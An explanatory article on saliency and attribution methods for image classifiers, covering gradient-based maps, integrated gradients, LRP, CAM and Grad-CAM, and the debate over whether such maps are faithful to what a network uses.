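# Global and per-example saliency methods for interpreting image classifiers

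## What a saliency map explains, and what "global" means

Saliency methods explain the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "car". They score each pixel or region of the picture by how much it contributed to that output, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the picture. Interest in these methods grew with neural networks, which classify images well but contain millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. Most saliency methods explain the decision on one picture. Others, which researchers call global, try to describe what a classifier relies on across a whole class or dataset.

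### From pixels to a class score

Most of this research concerns convolutional networks. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual classifier as two functions applied in turn, $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $f$ is the backbone and $g$ is the part that produces the class scores. The backbone of a convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. ResNet-50, a widely used network, converts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells each.

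A pooling step then averages each grid to a single number. What remains of the picture is a list of $K$ features, $h_1$ to $h_K$, which record how strongly each pattern occurred and no longer record where. The final layer is usually linear. For each class $c$ it holds one weight per feature, plus a constant, and computes

$$S_c = w_{c,1}h_1 + \dots + w_{c,K}h_K + b_c.$$

The number $S_c$ is the logit, or raw score, of class $c$. (Some older designs put further layers between the feature maps and the class scores, which matters for a few of the methods.) Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

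$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}.$$

If the logits for "horse", "car" and "dog" are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the "car" and "dog" logits by 2 each raises the probability of "horse" to about 0.94, even though the "horse" logit hasn't changed. An explanation of the probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes, so many methods explain the logit instead. When an image can have several labels at once, a sigmoid function converts each logit to a probability separately, so the logits of other classes don't affect it.

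### One image, one model, one output

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the standard definition of a saliency map, or attribution map. For an input $x$ with $N$ parts and a chosen output $c$, a method returns $N$ scores, $R^c_1$ to $R^c_N$, each meant to be the contribution of one part to the output's value, $S_c$. The saliency map is these scores arranged in the shape of the image. Positive scores mark parts that raised the output, and negative scores mark parts that lowered it. Some methods discard the sign, and some score large regions instead of single pixels.

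A saliency map depends on the image, the model and the chosen output. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of an octopus that a network labelled "eel" with 70% probability. The maps he shows for it are meant to explain why the "eel" score was high, not to show where the octopus is. The chapter also lists half a dozen other names for these maps, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

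### The 2013 paper with both questions in it

The term and much of the approach come from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013). They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the public ImageNet collection, and proposed two ways to visualise what it had learned. Both use the gradient of a class score, which measures how the score responds to small changes in each pixel.

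The image-specific class saliency map takes a photograph and a class, and ranks the photograph's pixels by their influence on the class score. The second method starts from a blank image. An optimiser adjusts the pixels until the logit for a class such as "goose" is high, which produces a synthetic picture of what the network associates with the class. Simonyan and colleagues stressed that this picture shows the network's notion of the class and doesn't belong to any particular image. They also tried maximising the softmax probability and got visually weaker pictures, as one would expect if the optimiser can raise that probability by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes.

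For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, one visualisation is enough. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the same for every image, so they show how sensitive the score is to each pixel in all images at once. Deep networks are not linear, and a pixel that matters in one photograph may be irrelevant in the next. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, illustrate this with ships. The useful evidence is the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. When they averaged the individual maps, the most salient region for "ship" was the centre of the image, which is true but not very informative.

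Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a local explanation as one that explains an individual decision, and a global explanation as one that explains the model and its logic as a whole. "Per-example" is clearer than "local", which also suggests a small patch of the picture. Wan and colleagues add a middle category, "semi-local", for explanations of a single class, which would include the synthetic goose. Many other writers call such explanations global, and this does little harm as long as readers remember that an explanation of "goose" may tell them nothing about "horse".

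*Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) recommends global explanations for model experts auditing a system, and per-example explanations for people who work with its outputs daily and must decide whether to trust a particular one.

### A horse classifier and a watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs, have a source tag, like a copyright watermark, in the lower left corner. A classifier can score well on "horse" by detecting the tag, and the test score won't reveal this because the test pictures have tags too. The researchers found that an older, non-convolutional classifier did this, while a deep network they fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider. However, deep models can also rely on the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class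 Classification* (2020), for example, reports that heat maps for a deep model trained to flag horse pictures as anomalies highlight the watermark.

A good saliency map of one tagged photograph could help show whether a convolutional horse classifier relies on the tag. If the highest scores are in the lower left corner, the corner mattered to that decision, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to expose the fault. However, that image must have a tag. If one horse picture in five has a tag, a person who checks the maps of five randomly chosen horse pictures has about a one in three chance of seeing no tag. With twenty pictures the chance falls to about 1%, but the person must then study twenty maps and notice that the corner keeps recurring. No single map shows the share of "horse" decisions that depend on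 the tag, which is the number an auditor would most want.

A map also doesn't show what in the corner mattered, which could be the lettering, the contrast between pale text and dark grass, or a border. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". In one of its examples, a network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. The maps for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60 all highlight the area around the eyes, but they don't show which features the network used there. According to the paper's analysis, the network responded to large round irides in the child, visible eye-white and eyebrows in the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the older person.

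Global explanations have roughly the opposite gaps. A synthetic "horse" image might contain strokes that look like lettering among the legs and manes, which would strongly suggest that tag-like patterns raise the horse logit. It would not show whether the tag decided the outcome for a given photograph with a horse in plain view. Achtibat and colleagues criticize this family of methods in general for showing features the model *can* use but not which ones it did use on a particular input. The synthetic image also would not supply the auditor's number, which requires a different sort of global explanation that gathers evidence from many real pictures.

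### Two more words that cause trouble

"Global" has another meaning that is easy to confuse with the one above. Some methods train a second neural network, the explainer, to produce saliency maps for a classifier. The explainer is trained once, on many images, and then returns a map for any new picture in a single pass. This is fast, but Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn in *Selective Explanations* that the output can be inaccurate and misleading. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call the explainer a "global selector model". It is global in the sense that the same network serves every image, but each map it produces is still for one picture. An auditor of the horse classifier who runs such an explainer on a tagged photograph learns about that photograph, as with any other per-example method.

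Ancona and colleagues use "global" differently, for a kind of per-example score. In their example, a model predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. An extra dollar adds more capital in the second investment, where the rate is 10 rather than 1.05, but the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. They call the rates "local" attributions and the amounts "global" ones. Both concern a single case, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states explicitly that methods that switch features off entirely are still local explanations in the ordinary sense. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of score can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, but "global" is an unfortunate label for a score that describes a single case.

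To measure how much each pixel contributes, one must choose an "empty" image that represents zero contribution, such as a black or blurred one. Many papers call this image the baseline; Gomez and Mouchère call it a reference image, which is less ambiguous. Several popular methods multiply a pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and its counterpart in the reference image. With a black reference image, the black parts of a black horse therefore score zero however the network uses them, while a white watermark can still score highly.

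"Baseline" also has its ordinary scientific meaning of a trivial method that a serious one should beat. Gomez and Mouchère include one in their benchmark, a plain average of the feature maps that ignores the class being explained. Random scores and edge detectors serve the same purpose. A blank map, with the same score everywhere, is also a baseline in this sense, but a blank image fed to the network is a reference image.

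### Faithful or merely convincing

Looking at a saliency map of the horse classifier cannot establish whether the map is right. A map seems good if its bright region covers the horse and broken if it covers a patch of grass, but these judgements measure only how convincing the map is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. They were writing about language models, but the same argument applies to image classifiers. A person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

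For a classifier that relies on the tag, a map centred on the horse is plausible but unfaithful. It is also harmful, because it would reassure someone checking the classifier for faults. The faithful map, which highlights the tag in the corner, looks like a mistake. Ancona and colleagues worry that people will therefore favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that more accurately reflect how the network works.

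Automatic scoring has the same problem if it builds in the same expectation. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though they had trained their network without object locations. This is respectable evidence that the maps often fall on the object, but overlap with the object is much weaker evidence that a map is a good explanation. Gomez and Mouchère note that overlap depends on the classifier as well as the map, so a faithful map scores poorly if the network uses the background.

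When a saliency map looks wrong, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether the method or the network is at fault. In one of Molnar's examples, a network labels a photograph "greyhound" with 35% probability, and Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, highlights only a book beside the dog. The method may have failed, or the network may really have used the book. We can't tell which from the map alone, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

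One can test a saliency map by editing the image and checking how the classifier's output changes. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the suspect classifier's score dropped markedly, while the deep network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the suspect classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This is good evidence that the map's bright corner was faithful, but it doesn't test the scores the map gave to other pixels.

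Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation would pass a complete check. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and one can always find inputs where the two diverge. Ancona and colleagues proved something similar for five common saliency methods. They required that the scores of any set of deleted pixels add up to the resulting change in the output. All five methods meet this requirement only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot represent the effects of pixels that matter in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which researchers should measure for particular models and kinds of input.

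## Tracing one prediction back to pixels with gradients and relevance scores

A neural network calculates a logit layer by layer, and one can work backwards from the logit to give every pixel a score. Five methods for doing this recur throughout the literature: the plain gradient, input times gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They often produce different maps for the same network and photograph because their scores measure different things. All five start with the final layer's weights for the chosen class, so retraining that layer alone can change the map.

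### The slope at one photograph

The plain gradient is the map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013. A deep network's logit is a complicated function of the image, but very close to a given photograph $x_0$ a linear approximation fits it well:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\ \text{at } x_0.$$

Backpropagation, which also computes slopes during training, finds every slope $w_i$ in a single backward pass through the network. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and therefore three slopes. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value of the three, which discards the sign.

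A score of 0.3 means that a tiny change to the pixel moves the logit by 0.3 times the size of the change. It does not mean that the pixel contributed 0.3 to the logit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how far apart the two can be with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, the on/off function in most convolutional networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient gives $x$ a score of 0, even though $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. Researchers call this saturation. An image classifier could behave the same way with a horse's mane, if the photograph shows so much mane that slightly more makes no difference.

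Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, at no real extra cost:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model, these products are the exact contributions to the score, apart from the constant term. This is the step from rates to amounts in the investment example. In a deep network, the slope holds only near the photograph, but multiplying by $x_i$ treats it as if it held down to zero. In the saturation example, the product is again zero (2 × 0 = 0). The method also gives zero to the black pixels of a black horse, or to average grey pixels if the images are shifted so that the average colour is zero.

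### Averaging over noise

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it divides the space of possible images into a huge number of small regions, each with a constant gradient. Two photographs that look identical can fall in different regions and have quite different gradients. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that in plain deep networks the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. The effect is much weaker in networks such as ResNet-50, where skip connections let a signal bypass some layers.

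SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the photograph $n$ times and averaging the gradients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Averaging gradients over 100 noisy copies of an image takes 100 backward passes. Each score is then the average slope across those copies. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 where the noisy input falls below 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the probability that noise moves the input from 2 to below 1. That probability is about 16% when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but about 3 in 100,000 when the standard deviation is 0.25. The score therefore depends on the size of the noise, which the method does not specify.

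### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures change over a distance. It starts from a reference image $x'$, moves in a straight line to the photograph $x$, and adds up the slopes on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained. In the saturation example with reference 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients therefore assigns the whole change in the output to $x$, whereas the plain gradient gave $x$ a score of 0.

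A program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path and uses a sum to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Each pixel's score is its share of the change in output as the whole picture fades in from the reference image. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so a user can check their total to see whether the program took enough steps. Scores can be positive or negative. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the insides of lesions scored negatively and their edges positively, which suggested to the researchers that the network responded to the boundaries.

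However, the score depends on the reference. With reference 1 instead of 0, the saturation example gives a score of 0, because the output is 1 at both ends of the path. With reference 0.5 the score is 0.5, and with reference −2 it is 3. Each score correctly measures how much the output changed from its value at the chosen reference.

When a model has two inputs, changing the reference can also shift credit between them without changing the total. Suppose a model returns the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the input is (1, 3). From the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the full change of 1 to $x_1$. From the reference (0.9, 0), where the model's output is also 0, it assigns 0.07 to $x_1$ and 0.93 to $x_2$. The choice of method matters too. With the reference at (0, 0), a method from game theory that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders gives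 each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one method's result for the (0, 0) reference to the other's seems somewhat subjective.

One recommendation is to use a reference image that has a near-zero score and conveys no signal, such as a black image or pure noise. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because a carefully altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still contain structure that would show up in the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) criticizes the all-zero reference because the resulting scores mix a pixel's importance with its distance from zero. One alternative it discusses is the average of the training images, although this may not look like any real photograph. Another is to average the scores over many training images used as references, which avoids relying on a single choice. A third is to use an image of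 a different class, which changes the question to why the network chose this class over that one. Tests that delete pixels can't determine which reference is best, because they require a reference too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the reference chosen for the test affects which saliency methods score best.

### Why the right total can hide the wrong map

Completeness constrains only the sum of a map's relevance scores, so a complete map can still misrepresent what drove the decision. Suppose the "horse" logit is 10 points higher for a photograph than for the reference image. If the photograph has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, a uniform map that gives each pixel 10/50,176 is complete. A map that puts all 10 points on the horse's left ear is also complete, even if the classifier relied on the source tag in the corner.

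Further axioms exclude such maps. One requires that an input the model doesn't use score zero. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that these axioms and a few more single out integrated gradients once the reference is fixed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method. Its proofs establish which method follows from the axioms, but not whether a map that obeys them reflects what the classifier used.

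Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth models, if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused inputs a score of zero, its scores equal the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the model is linear and can grow with the model's curvature. They suggest that such methods may therefore share the known faults of input times gradient, including its tendency to behave like an edge detector. This is a reasonable worry, but the theorem still allows large differences between the maps. Their bound on the remainder also grows with the number of inputs, about 150,000 for a standard colour image, and in the saturation example the remainder is the entire score.

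### A path through distributions

A straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through very dim images unlike most of the network's training images, and the network's behaviour on them affects the scores. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolate this problem with functions of two inputs. They put a bump in the function's output and move it around a circle while explaining the same distant point. The integrated gradients scores change substantially when the bump crosses the line between the reference and that point, producing artefacts they call shadows.

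Their own method, Reveal-IG, follows a path through distributions of images. It starts with random static around the average colour and gradually narrows the distribution until it contains only slightly noisy versions of the photograph. At each stage it estimates the average logit $G$ over random samples. Each pixel $i$ has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Its score is the change in $G$ that comes from moving the mean, plus the change that comes from narrowing the spread:

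$$R_i = \int_{\text{path}} G_{\mu_i}\,d\mu_i + \int_{\text{path}} G_{\sigma_i}\,d\sigma_i,$$

where $G_{\mu_i}$ and $G_{\sigma_i}$ are the slopes of $G$ with respect to the mean and the standard deviation.

The scores add up to the change in the average logit, which differs slightly from the change in the logit itself. In the saturation example, the average output rises from −0.08 to 1.00 along a path from noise centered at 0 with standard deviation 1 to noise centered at 2 with standard deviation 0.25, so $x$ gets a score of 1.08.

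Murphy and Shrestha tested the method with a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table's two middle columns show results from a test that removes and restores pixels in order of their scores, where higher values are better. The last column shows the share of positive score that falls on the object. Blur-IG is an older variant of integrated gradients whose path goes from a blurred picture to a sharp one.

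| Method | Pixel test, sign ignored | Pixel test, positive scores only | Positive score on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.00 | 49% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Blur-IG | 0.20 | 0.08 | 57% |
| Reveal-IG | 0.20 | 0.23 | 60% |

Reveal-IG ties with Blur-IG when the test ignores the sign of the scores, but does better when the test uses only positive scores, which are meant to mark evidence *for* the class. The same pattern holds for a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and combines information across them. On that model, Reveal-IG gets 0.38 and Blur-IG 0.37 when the sign is ignored, compared with 0.50 and 0.27 when only positive scores are used. SmoothGrad's drop from 0.17 to 0.02 on the ResNet suggests that it finds influential pixels but is poor at distinguishing evidence for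 the class from evidence against it.

Despite these results, Reveal-IG's accuracy appears low in absolute terms. Another test measures how well the summed scores of randomly chosen pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG gets 0.08 and its nearest rival 0.04. Ancona and colleagues, who devised the test, measured a correlation. If these figures are also correlations, 0.08 leaves more than 99% of the variation unexplained. Reveal-IG is also slower, taking about 1.1 seconds per map, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients with the same number of steps. It also treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so its early samples look no more like photographs than a black image does.

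### Passing relevance down the layers

LRP doesn't require a reference image. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and passes it down, layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance among the neurons $i$ below it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i W_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k a_k W_{kj} + b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $W_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The relevance scores of the pixels form the saliency map, which takes one backward pass to compute. Each score is meant to be the pixel's share of the logit.

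Ancona and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network this basic rule is equivalent to input times gradient. If we divide each neuron's relevance by its activation and call the result $r_j$, the rule becomes $r_i = \sum_j W_{ij} r_j$ over the active neurons, which is how backpropagation computes gradients. So $x$ again scores 0 in the saturation example, because the constant 1 in the formula receives all of the relevance.

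What to do with the constants is a real difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. If the constants keep their share of relevance, both networks yield scores of 3 and −1, which add up to 2 instead of 1. If the constants get no relevance, the scores add up to 1 but differ between the networks, with 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ and 2 and −1 for $g$. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this difference as a fault, since two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer might reasonably disagree.

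Many users prefer a version of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_i W_{ij}]^+}{\Sigma_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i W_{ij}]^-}{\Sigma_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The superscripts mark the sizes of the positive and negative parts, and each $\Sigma_j$ is the total of the corresponding parts, including constants. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative contributions. This produces tidy maps, but it can seriously weaken their dependence on the class being explained. For example, suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance straight down and one third across. If all the relevance starts at the "horse" neuron, the split one layer down is 67 to 33. If it starts at the "car" neuron, the split is 33 to 67. Four layers down, the splits are 50.6 to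 49.4 and 49.4 to 50.6, so the maps for "horse" and "car" are almost the same.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that repeated multiplication by non-negative numbers has this effect in general. They also found that the maps from several modified backward rules hardly depended on the network's later layers. One exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference image.

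Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, has a related problem. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU if the neuron was active on the photograph. Guided backpropagation also requires the backward signal to be positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this extra condition makes the method partly reconstruct the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. A crisp outline of a horse in such a map therefore mostly reflects the content of the photograph rather than the basis for the classifier's prediction.

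*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes both gradients and LRP mathematically as a game between two players who move backwards through the network. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops the game or lets it continue to a neuron in the layer below, and the turn passes to the opponent if the connecting weight is negative. The paper proves that if both play optimally, a pixel's gradient is the difference between how often the game reaches that pixel on one player's turn and on the other's, with each visit weighted by the connections along the way. In a second game, the players choose routes partly at random, and the same difference, multiplied by the output, gives exactly the scores of the $\alpha\beta$ rule.

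The advantage of this view is that it describes the full set of routes, which the map only summarises. Many different sets of routes can end at the same pixels. When the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, the routes changed clearly even where the maps still looked alike. The view also suggests new rules, such as making the players favour the strongest connections. One of these rules located objects better than every other method in a test on a vision transformer, though that doesn't establish faithfulness. For transformers, the method takes as given which patches the network attended to, so the map can't explain why it attended to them. The equivalence proofs are useful for comparing methods, but being the solution of a game doesn't make a rule more faithful.

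### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) makes the most general criticism of these methods. It treats reading a saliency map as a statistical test. The user must decide from the scores whether something is true of the classifier, for example whether brightening a certain pixel slightly would raise the "horse" logit. The test has two success rates, which are how often the user answers "yes" when the truth is yes and how often they answer "no" when it is no. Someone who ignores the map and always answers "yes" has rates of 100% and 0%, and someone who tosses a coin has rates of 50% and 50%. The two rates always add up to 100% for a user who guesses without the map.

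The theorem is that, if the scores come from a complete and linear method, no way of reading them can guarantee a higher total than guessing does. Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method that averages over many combinations of present and absent inputs. The theorem also assumes that the classifier comes from a moderately rich class of models, which can behave one way near the image and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The last assumption is that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the image, while the reference lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

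If a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, completeness and linearity together imply that input $i$ has the score $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. This score doesn't depend on the shape of $f_i$ between or around the baseline $x'_i$ and the input $x_i$. For example, the models $x/2$, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which saturates, and $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which climbs to 2 and then falls, all return 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x$ a score of 1 in each. But a small increase from $x = 2$ raises the output of the first, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third, so you can't predict the effect of such a change from the score alone.

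Although the plain gradient is not complete, it distinguishes the three models, with slopes of ½, 0 and −1. It fails on questions about larger changes, as the saturation example shows, so the theorem doesn't imply that it is better than integrated gradients in general. The theorem shows that a method can be excellent for one question and useless for another, and that knowing a method is complete and linear isn't enough to tell which questions its maps can be used to answer.

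The theorem covers only the worst case. It shows that the map will mislead any reader for *some* models in the class, but not how often trained image classifiers resemble those models. Integrated gradients may do better than guessing on most real networks. But users can't tell from the scores whether their network is one of the misleading cases, so the burden is on advocates of these methods to show by experiment that it isn't.

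### Ways around the theorem

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which function the model might be, meaning that the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. By this standard, even the plain gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because functions with the same value and slope at one point can differ in almost any way elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature have known limits, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation also holds in a region around the input.

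Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless". That seems too strong for image classifiers, because the proofs concern tabular data and very broad sets of functions, and training produces only a small part of those sets. They also cite earlier findings, consistent with their theory, that gradients are often easier for people to interpret in networks that are robust to small changes in the image.

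*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving each input one score fails even for some very simple functions in which inputs matter jointly. It scores groups of inputs together instead, and proves that groups can succeed where single scores fail. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would give up completeness and keep linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, gives up both. It only compares scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing and their sum has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but this doesn't show that its scores are right. Reveal-IG gets around the theorem only in part. It is linear, and it is complete for the average logit, so two models with the same averages at both ends of the path can get the same scores even if they slope in opposite directions at the photograph.

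Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the horse classifier, an auditor could edit the source tag out of many pictures and record how far the "horse" logit falls in each. This measures the tag's effect directly, but the auditor must first suspect the tag, perhaps because of a saliency map.

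## Maps from feature activations and from masking the image

Scores for single pixels tend to be noisy, and they depend on how a method treats every layer between the pixels and the logit. Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids most of those layers by going back only to the last feature maps, which still record roughly where each pattern occurred. Masking methods hide parts of the photograph and measure the change in the output, and most of them ignore the layers altogether. An auditor who cuts out the source tag runs the same kind of test, but masking methods don't require anyone to suspect the tag first.

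### Class activation mapping

Many convolutional networks of the early 2010s passed their feature maps through several fully connected layers, which mix the values from every cell of every map. This made it hard to work out how much one cell contributed to a class score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed these layers from AlexNet and VGG and added one convolutional layer. They averaged each of its feature maps to a single number (global average pooling), fed the averages to one linear layer, and retrained the networks on ImageNet.

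Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells. Each feature $h_k$ is then the average of $A^k_{ij}$ over the cells. If we put this into the formula for the logit and change the order of the sums, we get

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the logit minus the constant. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero, so the map divides the whole logit among the cells. Computing the map requires no gradients or reference image. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it.

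All classes share the same feature maps, so one class's map differs from another's only because of the final layer's weights. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the round top and the "palace" map highlighted the flat part below. Zhou and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for other datasets on the frozen features and drew maps with the new weights. In pictures of human actions, the map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush.

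The new architecture made the networks less accurate, as their error rates on ImageNet show:

| Network | Original error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |

Adding two more convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error back down to 44.9%. GoogLeNet had no stack of fully connected layers to remove. It lost accuracy because Zhou and colleagues removed some of its convolutional layers to get feature maps of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. Its error at locating objects, with five guesses allowed per picture, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. Networks such as ResNet-50 already end in average pooling and one linear layer, so using CAM doesn't reduce their accuracy.

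### Weights from gradients

In 2017, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to draw similar maps without changing or retraining the network. Where no single weight connects a feature map to the class, they use the average slope of the logit over the map's cells:

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A^k\Big).$$

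The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence for the class. They found that maps without the ReLU located objects less well. Removing the negative values means the scores no longer add up to the logit.

On CAM's architecture, the slope is $w_{c,k}/Z$ in every cell, so the average slope is the same. Grad-CAM therefore gives CAM's map divided by $Z$, with negative cells set to zero. The division makes no visible difference because programs rescale maps before displaying them.

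With an unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error at locating objects was 56.5% with one guess and 46.4% with five. CAM's errors on a retrained version were 57.2% and 45.1%, so the maps are about equally good by this measure. Grad-CAM also lets the classifier keep its original error rate of 30.4%, compared with 33.4% after retraining.

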